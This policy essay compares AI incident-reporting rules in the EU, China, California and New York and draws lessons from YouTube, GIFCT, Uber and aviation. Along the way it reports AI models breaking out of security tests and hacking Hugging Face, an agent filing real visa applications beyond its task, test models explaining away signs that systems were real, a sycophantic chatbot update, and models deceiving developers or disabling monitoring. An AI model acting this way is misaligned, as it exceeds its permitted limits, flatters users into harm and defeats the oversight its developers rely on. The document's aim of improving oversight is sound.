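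The AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code promise to include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause in their reports, to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to file a final report within 60 days after that. The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

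China's 2023 measures mainly concern what a service publishes. A provider that finds unlawful content must remove it, adjust the model where necessary and tell the authorities.

### What California and New York leave out

The two states count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
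- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
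- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

These thresholds are high enough that neither law would require a company to report the theft of its most capable model until someone was hurt.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, called the gap in the law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack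 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's first yearly summary may therefore list few incidents or none. That would say more about the definition than about how often models fail.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A company could report on time and then delete the logs showing what its model did.

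Federal agencies have adopted a broader definition, but only in voluntary guidance. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response. A White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and NIST and two security agencies published recommended practices. The recommended practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, but they would not count as a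 critical safety incident in California.

More mandatory rules may follow. The Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require incident reports nationally and override some state rules, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

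### Three cases

The table shows how the four sets of rules would apply to three kinds of incident, treating New York's as already in force. The last column shows whether the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about such cases.

| Case | California and New York | EU | China | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after months of conversation | No report | Probably a report, if the replies contributed | A report if the replies were unlawful | Not covered |
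| A jailbreak spreads online with no known victim | No report | No report | A report if the provider finds unlawful output | Covered if it threatens public safety or national security |
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | No report | No report unless serious harm follows | No report unless the output is unlawful | Not covered |

A single suicide is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It probably wouldn't count as a loss of control either, because a chatbot that gives a terrible answer to a user's message is still running where its developer deployed it. But neither state defines loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that it does.

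The EU's wording fits better because it includes deaths that a model led to indirectly. The company could still deny that its model contributed, as OpenAI does in the Raine lawsuit. The company also has to learn of the death, and it may do so only when relatives read the conversations and contact a lawyer or a journalist. To address this, the EU's code requires companies to watch for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases.

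The jailbreak is not a critical safety incident because no one has been hurt and the deception comes from the user rather than the model. The technique that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 would not have qualified either. China's rules depend on the content of the output, so a provider there may have to report a jailbreak that produced forbidden material even if nobody acted on it.

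Authorities are least likely to hear about the flattering update. If someone in the EU stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice and became seriously ill, the company might have to report it, and its analysis of the cause could reveal the faulty update. But by then the update could have affected millions of people. The hypothetical chatbot that encourages dangerous fasts could also advise 4,000 people a week without triggering a report in California or New York.

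### Sharing information with competitors

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share three types of information:

- vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks

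The agreement covers national security and public safety, so it clearly applies to a jailbreak that helps someone make a nerve agent. A company that found a reward signal that encourages delusions would have no clear reason to share this under the agreement, although a competitor might be training on a similar signal. In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that details of how members use the agreement were unclear. The institute also found no public sign that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

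*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. This is a good argument for sharing more about malfunctions, because companies that hear about another's failure can check their own records for similar ones.

The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and warns governments not to let information sharing accidentally trigger reporting duties. Suppose one developer tells another, "Your model tried to disable our monitoring software." In New York, that message might give the second company enough reason to believe an incident had occurred, which would start its 72-hour reporting deadline. Companies might then prefer not to receive such warnings, or word them too vaguely to be useful. A law could reduce this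 problem by giving the recipient a few days to check a competitor's warning before the deadline starts, except when lives are at risk.

### How quickly and how publicly to report

The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Anthropic needed more than a week to trace the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI published its fuller explanation of the GPT-4o update about a week after the update's release. A company required to report a cause within 72 hours might identify the wrong one.

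But neither state requires a full analysis by its deadline. A developer can report what it knows, say that the cause is still unclear, and amend the report later. The EU's code also separates the first report from the final one. The Forum's warning is a weak objection to a rule that requires a brief notice, though it would be sound if the rule required a complete explanation in three days.

A fast first report can help the authorities protect people while the company is still investigating. It can also reveal that two developers have the same problem, which neither may notice alone. Mandatory reporting is especially useful when disclosure would embarrass the company, since the company is then least likely to report voluntarily. GovAI notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures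 by AI developers, government evaluators, and companies that AI agents had breached.

However, a short reporting deadline does not speed up detection. Anthropic did not detect July's false murder tip until late September, and told the Philadelphia police in early October. Under California's rules, the 15-day deadline would have started running only in late September. Shortening it to one day would have saved the police much less time than better monitoring could have. California's form requires only the date of the incident. An authority that wants to reduce such delays should also ask for the date of discovery, so it can see how long the company took to notice.

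GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels could work together. A vague rule on near misses could produce too many trivial reports for officials to handle. A sensible rule would require reports when a model gets past a security control, even if it does no damage, and make reports of lesser problems voluntary.

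If the reports were public, companies could switch off products, such as medical chatbots, that they had built on a faulty model, and researchers could check the developer's explanation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but confidential reports provide that evidence only to the officials who read them. A public report of an unfixed jailbreak would also help attackers, however, and lawmakers in both states chose confidentiality. A compromise would be to publish each report once the developer has fixed the problem, without users' personal details or working attack prompts.

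The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage candour, even when reports are confidential. California exempts reports from public records requests, but nothing in the statute stops a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in court. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours that protect companies that report early and honestly. The protection should cover the report but leave the underlying logs and messages available to courts. Otherwise, a company could keep evidence from an injured user by putting it in a report.

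### What developers and databases disclose

Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosures, and each type has different gaps.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about people who misuse their models. These often explain an attacker's methods in detail, which helps other companies recognise the same attacker. But each company chooses which cases to include, and a long report could mean either that misuse is common or that the investigators are good at finding it.

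Developers' transparency pages publish counts, such as Anthropic's figures for banned accounts, appeals, child-abuse reports and law enforcement requests. These figures measure what the company did, and most concern misuse. A chatbot can encourage a user's delusion without this leading to a ban, an appeal or a police request, and in that case the totals would not include the person harmed.

Post-incident accounts are much better at explaining causes. OpenAI, in its account of the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic, in its account of its faulty training environments, both admitted mistakes that outsiders could not have established alone. However, the company decides which incidents to write about and when to publish. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SB 53 has since required large developers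 to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it defines these so narrowly that developers can leave out sycophancy and self-harm.

Independent databases can include incidents that a company would rather not publicize. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the few existing databases rely mainly on news and other public reports. They therefore miss harms that no journalist or researcher hears about, and the number of entries partly depends on how much the press covers AI.

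The OECD's incident monitor also has at least two entries about Grok's sexualised images, so counting entries would count some events more than once. Its machine-written summaries can mislead too. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and omits the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Someone reading only this entry might conclude that correcting the configuration had solved the problem. The OECD states that these entries do not represent its official views.

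Harm from models that people run on their own computers is the hardest to record. The developer of such a model usually can't see what it does, and SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports about models below its computing threshold. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The first useful report of such a worm would probably come from the owner of an infected computer.

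## What practice in social media, ride-hailing and aviation suggests

Social media companies, ride-hailing companies and airlines were looking for rare harms among huge numbers of ordinary events long before chatbots existed. AI developers can borrow their methods, but differences between the fields affect which ones are useful. An AI developer can change the model itself, much as an aircraft manufacturer can redesign a part. Chatbot conversations are mostly private. A model's outputs also vary, so blocking one harmful reply does little to prevent the next.

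### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million videos in the first quarter of 2021. That figure could rise because people uploaded more bad videos or because YouTube got better at finding them, so it is a poor measure of how much harm viewers encounter. YouTube therefore also publishes a violative view rate, the estimated share of all views in a quarter that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. It counts views because a bad video does more damage when more people watch it.

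Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how it works:

1. A classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean that the video is more likely to break the rules.
2. YouTube divides views into five groups, four based on the score and one for videos that have no score yet.
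3. Every day it draws a random sample of views from each group, and takes a larger share from the riskier groups.
4. Trained reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules.
5. YouTube weights each group's rate by the group's share of all views and adds the results.

An AI developer could do the same with conversations. Suppose reviewers read 4,000 in a day, the daily sample size in Barnett's calculations, and find 88 harmful replies.

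| Classifier score | Share of all conversations | Conversations sampled | Harmful replies found | Rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2,500 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Medium | 4% | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| High | 1% | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The estimated overall rate is (0.95 × 0.04%) + (0.04 × 1%) + (0.01 × 10%), or about 0.18%. Dividing 88 by 4,000 would give 2.2%, which is far too high because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of risky conversations than overall traffic does. The margin of error for one day is roughly 0.08 percentage points either way, compared with 0.13 for a simple random sample of the same size. If every day of a 91-day quarter looked like this, the margin for the quarter would be about 0.009 points.

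The low-scoring group is the most useful for finding what the classifier misses. Its single harmful reply contributes about a fifth of the estimate because it represents many others that nobody flagged, which a developer would miss by reviewing only flagged conversations.

YouTube's published margins are similarly small, at about 0.01 percentage points in early 2021, but they account only for random sampling error. If reviewers wrongly judged one in 1,000 acceptable conversations to be harmful, the estimate in the example would rise by 0.1 points, more than ten times the quarterly margin. Barnett thought such mistakes were probably uncommon, because YouTube audits its reviewers and lets them consult colleagues, but he did not evaluate their decisions or have access to the underlying data. His conclusion also misstates the rate as about 0.01%, while his table gives 0.17% to 0.20%.

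The share of YouTube views that went to rule-breaking videos fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to between 0.08% and 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Some of that fall may come from changes in the method, which YouTube regularly revises. The rate dropped by about half in the third quarter of 2021 alone. Changes to the rules also affect the rate, and a stricter gambling policy raised it slightly in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A developer that wants comparable figures could judge one sample under both the old and the new rules each time it changes them.

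AI developers would do well to publish a quarterly rate of harmful replies that reached users, with a margin of error. OpenAI's prevalence figures from October 2025 are the nearest equivalent, but they describe the state of users rather than the quality of the answers. The main obstacle is privacy. YouTube's reviewers mostly watch videos that are already public, whereas the example would require people to read 364,000 private conversations a quarter. Reading only 400 a day would widen the quarterly margin to about 0.03 percentage points, which is still precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate. Removing names and sampling only from users who have agreed to it would further reduce the intrusion, though the result would then describe only those users.

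### GIFCT's crisis protocol

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none reported it while it was running. According to Facebook's figures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload over the next 24 hours and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared, so roughly one copy in five got past the first check. Some people had edited the video to defeat Facebook's matching software, and others had filmed a screen with a phone. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

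The attack led the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017, to create a shared crisis protocol. By 2022 the protocol had three levels, which GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) describes.

| Former level | What activated it during a terrorist or mass violence event |
|---|---|
| Content Incident Protocol | The attacker or an accomplice made a video showing murder or attempted murder, and it was on a member's platform or bound to reach one |
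| Content Incident | The same, but with photographs, audio or text, which could also show other violence from the attack |
| Incident | Related content whose nature was unclear, or an event with international media attention or a significant online element |

Staff could apply most of these criteria by answering yes or no, which takes less judgement than scoring a jailbreak on Anthropic's CJS scale. In 2025 GIFCT replaced the levels with three types of activation that are not ranked by severity. The first is for material that the attacker made, the second for attackers who made no such material but have a large online presence, and the third for confusing or drawn-out events.

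When an activation concerns material made by the attacker, members can add hashes of it to a shared database. Each company decides what to do about matches on its own platform. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing some 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. A wrongly included item can still lead to mistakes on many platforms at once. Members can give feedback on each other's entries, but only about 2% of the hashes had received any.

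GIFCT first used the protocol on 9 October 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Members were in contact about five hours before the formal declaration, which came 54 minutes after GIFCT learned that the attacker's video was circulating. GIFCT (2019) called the activation productive but said it needed to streamline its decisions. Members shared hashes of 36 distinct videos, far fewer than after Christchurch. GIFCT presented this as a sign that the material had less impact, but the Otago Daily Times' *Social networks withhold data on shooting video* reported that the companies would not release the figures needed to check. The Counter Extremism Project's *Clip from Halle Shooter's Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube* found that someone uploaded a propaganda video containing a clip of the Halle footage to YouTube four days after the attack, and that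 it stayed up for about 16 hours.

A harder test of the protocol came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The streaming service Twitch ended his broadcast within two minutes of the first violence, and at most 28 people had watched it. GIFCT activated the protocol about two hours after the attack, and over the next day members added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos to its database. Millions of people still saw the footage. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) explains that people posted links on large platforms to copies on smaller sites, many of which were not members and could not use the database. GIFCT had planned to add web links and the text of attackers' manifestos to the database but had not finished.

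Ofcom compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis that September, when GIFCT activated the same level. Members added only about 50 items after Memphis, and the footage spread much less. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response seemed to have had very little effect on how far each video spread, and suggested that a small group of committed supporters explained the wider spread of the Buffalo video. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as attackers' supporters may have tried much harder to spread one video than the other. Some experts told Ofcom that the protocol had significantly reduced the spread of such material on members' own platforms, which may well be true even if the footage remained easy to find elsewhere.

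### Why hashes help less with new outputs

Matching works for the Christchurch copies because they all came from one video. Hash-comparison software can recognise files that are identical or look nearly the same, and 800 versions are few enough for companies to share a list of their hashes. But a person with a working jailbreak can ask a model for 800 images with no common original, so a hash of one won't match the rest. Text is harder still to match, since a model can give the same dangerous instructions in entirely different words each time.

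Hashes remain useful once someone posts a chatbot's output elsewhere. If xAI had shared hashes of Grok's images of undressed women and children, other platforms could have recognised copies. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, the same year X left, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that use the database or are preparing to. GIFCT notes that those members deal mainly with material that users upload.

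For new outputs, developers would get more from sharing the technique that produced them. The rapid-response experiments described earlier found that one example of a jailbreak can be enough to train a classifier that also stops many variants. A shared protocol could have written triggers and let each company decide on its own response, as GIFCT's does. A reasonable trigger would be that a technique produces severe harm on one developer's model and works on at least one other. The alert should also go to companies outside the main industry group, because the Buffalo footage stayed up on sites outside GIFCT's protocol. Those companies might need a summary instead of the working prompt, since sharing the prompt more widely makes a leak more likely.

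Developers can also learn from GIFCT's work that doesn't involve hashes. GIFCT activated its framework 14 times in 2025. Only two activations enabled members to share hashes of an attacker's material, and in the other 12, members exchanged information about the event. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists an advisory for the Tumbler Ridge shooting on 11 February 2026, the day after the attack. A similar alert could prompt every AI developer to check whether an attacker had used its chatbot. OpenAI found Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public, and other companies may not think to search for an attacker's accounts.

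### Uber's categories for sexual misconduct

Companies can't count a harm or share information about it until their staff define it the same way. In 2017 Uber's managers recognised that the company's system for classifying reports of sexual misconduct had too few categories and left too much to each employee's judgement. Uber brought in RALIANCE, a US partnership against sexual violence, and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. In 2018 the two organisations published a taxonomy of 21 categories, of which 11 cover misconduct, such as leering and explicit comments, and 10 cover assault, from attempted touching to rape.

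Each category describes a behaviour. "Non-consensual kissing of a non-sexual body part" is clumsy, but two employees are more likely to agree on whether it applies than on whether "serious" or "inappropriate" does. The categories do not overlap, and if a report describes several behaviours, staff classify it by the most severe.

RALIANCE's *Examining Uber's Use of the Sexual Misconduct and Violence Taxonomy* (2019), which Uber funded, describes how the company handles reports. Software picks out reports from the app and website that seem to concern safety. A team confirms this and decides whether the report is urgent. For urgent reports, a second team contacts the person who reported, puts a hold on the accused person's account and assigns a first category. Investigators then speak to both sides, check records such as location data, and may change the category. Finally, an auditor classifies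 the report independently. If the auditor disagrees with the investigator, the report goes to another auditor, and difficult cases can go to managers, lawyers or outside experts.

RALIANCE and the Urban Institute tested the results by classifying a random sample of 383 reports themselves. They chose the same category as Uber's staff in 70% of cases, or 73% after allowing for a category that nobody had told them about. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

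κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Uber's kappa was 0.66, or 0.70 after the adjustment, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". With so many categories, chance would produce agreement on only about one report in ten. OpenAI's clinicians agreed at a similar rate, 71% to 77%, but they were choosing between two answers. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.48. A developer that publishes an agreement rate should therefore publish kappa with it.

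Some disagreements arose because staff could not tell whether "he was trying to kiss me" described an attempt or a completed act. Some reports used words such as "pervert" without describing any behaviour, and Uber had created an "insufficient information" category for cases like these. An AI developer would have the same problem with a label such as "encouraged self-harm". It could replace that label with narrower ones, such as "gave a method", "praised a plan" and "discouraged the user from telling someone". Clinicians and people who have been through such crises should help write these labels, as outside experts did for Uber.

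Two changes would make the taxonomy fit chatbots better. First, reviewers should be able to apply several labels, because Uber's rule of recording only the most severe behaviour would hide useful information about a user who writes about both suicide and shooting classmates. Second, they should label the user's situation and the model's reply separately, since a good answer to a desperate message is not a failure. AI developers have an advantage over Uber in labelling incidents because they often have the full conversation, whereas Uber usually has to reconstruct what happened inside a car.

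Auditing every case, as Uber does, would be too much work for a small developer. The National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC, 2019) advises companies to match the audit to their size and suggests starting with a few experts whose decisions set the standard for everyone else. Uber aimed for 95% agreement among the agents who handle reports and 85% between its auditors and an answer key. A developer could set similar targets for each category, because average agreement can be high even when nobody applies one of the categories consistently.

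### What Uber chose to publish

Uber's public safety reports cover only five of the 21 categories, which the company chose because they were the most serious, had reliable data and could be compared with national figures. Auditors agreed with each other more than 85% of the time on four of the five and 78% of the time on the fifth, attempted rape. Uber received nearly 6,000 reports in these categories for 2017 and 2018 (Winsor, 2019, *Uber reveals nearly 6,000 incidents of sexual assaults in new safety report*) and 3,824 for the next two years (Fortune, 2022). The rate per trip fell by 38%, but fewer people rode during the pandemic, and Uber acknowledged that this might explain the fall.

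The categories that Uber left out of its safety reports contain far more incident reports than those it included. In a later defence of its record, Uber wrote that reports of all kinds amounted to 0.006% of 6.3 billion US trips, or roughly 380,000 reports. That is nearly 40 times the number in the first two safety reports combined, and the difference in the periods covered cannot explain so wide a gap. Uber fairly pointed out that some reports were mistaken or came from people who wanted a refund, and that the most serious kind occurred on one trip in five million. But a passenger who read only the safety reports would have had little idea how common harassment was.

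Disclosure can also lapse. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that as of June 2026 the ride-hailing companies it examined had not reported the number of assaults for 2023 through 2025. One of the companies had reported 75,693 incidents of less severe assault and misconduct.

Uber's incentives may affect which incidents it counts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) cited a Washington Post investigation into how Uber told staff handling its most sensitive cases to treat the company's interests. An outside check on labels cannot correct for reports that staff discouraged or victims never made. Uber noted that two out of three sexual assaults are not reported to the police.

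AI developers could avoid the worst of this by publishing a total for every category, including those with unreliable labels, along with the labelers' agreement rate for each. They should set the categories and publication dates in advance, so that readers would notice if a bad year were left out. OpenAI could do this in its promised Community Safety Report. The report should include less severe categories because they can give early warning. For example, flattery seemed a minor fault in GPT-4o until users described the model approving of dangerous decisions.

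### Confidential near-miss reports in aviation

Uber and YouTube mostly count harm that has already happened, while aviation also collects reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia during its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

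The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began running it as a neutral third party. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA's analysts read each report, may phone the person who sent it for details, and then remove names and other identifying information.

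The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report promptly. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, people who lack the necessary competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

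NASA sends alerts about hazards to those who can correct them, such as the FAA, an airport or an aircraft manufacturer. It also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database. If several pilots report confusing two similar switches, for example, the manufacturer can learn of a design problem before it causes a crash. NASA cannot order anyone to act, though the FAA can require changes to aircraft. NASA has received well over a million reports, but because reporting is voluntary, their number does not show how often a hazard occurs. No one can say how much of aviation's improved safety comes from the reporting system, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

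A similar system for AI would take anonymous reports from engineers, as Turri suggests, and also from reviewers, contractors and outside testers. They could report a harmful update that a colleague caught just before release, or a correct warning that a reviewer dismissed as a false alarm. In the US, the reports could go to NIST, which writes guidance but does not fine companies. Its analysts could combine reports from several developers and warn all of them about faults they share.

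Engineers at AI companies would need different protection from pilots. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, whereas an engineer is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A promise from a regulator would not prevent either, so a law would have to bar employers from retaliating and override agreements that forbid such reports. Removing names would also hide less than it does in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps ten people at one AI company know about a given fault. Analysts might have to wait for similar reports from two or three companies before publishing, or publish only the general lesson.

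The reporting system should not replace mandatory reports to the authorities. Aviation has both, and the protection for people who report to NASA does not cover accidents. Similarly, protection for people who report chatbot incidents should not cover deaths to which a chatbot contributed.

### Assessing a company's process

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group that technology companies formed in 2021, assesses a company's overall practices, whereas a near-miss report covers a single event. Its members commit to considering safety when they develop a product, writing clear rules and explaining how they make them, enforcing those rules, improving their methods, and publishing information about all of this. Assessors look at the practices behind each commitment and rate their maturity on a five-step scale, which runs from staff improvising to a documented process that the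 company measures and keeps improving. Larger companies and riskier products get a more thorough assessment.

The framework would fit parts of an AI developer's work with little change. An assessor could ask whether someone is responsible for each temporary line in a system prompt, whether a second person approves edits to the prompt, and whether the test set still covers old failures. Such an assessment at xAI might have exposed weaknesses in the prompt controls before Grok's extremist posts of July 2025.

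A company with a mature process can still release a harmful model. OpenAI had an established launch review when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Companies also assessed themselves in the partnership's first assessments, published in 2022. For AI developers, the ratings would be more convincing if outsiders assigned them and compared them with results, such as the rate of harmful replies in a random sample. If a company scored well on process while that rate was rising, the assessors would have reason to reconsider their questions.

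### Reviewers' working conditions

All these methods depend on people who read or watch disturbing material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The settlement suggests that Facebook took the claims seriously, though it does not prove that the work caused each person's illness. AI developers have relied on the same kind of labour. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic text. The firm that employed them ended its contract with OpenAI early.

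Reviewing chatbot conversations is likely to be hard in different ways from moderating social media. A moderator may see a violent video for a few seconds, but someone deciding whether to call the police has to read weeks of messages from a person in despair, and may never learn what happened afterwards. Some measures used in social media, such as blurring images or muting sound, don't apply to text. Shorter shifts, counselling that the employer cannot monitor, the right to decline a case without giving a reason, and training still would. Uber gives new safety agents six to eight weeks of training, part of which covers their own wellbeing.

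Summaries like those Anthropic uses to review accounts can also spare reviewers some of the reading. Developers should extend the same protections to contractors, who often do the most distressing work with the least support. Developers could track whether decisions made later in a shift are changed more often on appeal or audit. If mistakes become more common after the fourth hour, shorter shifts would protect users as well as staff.
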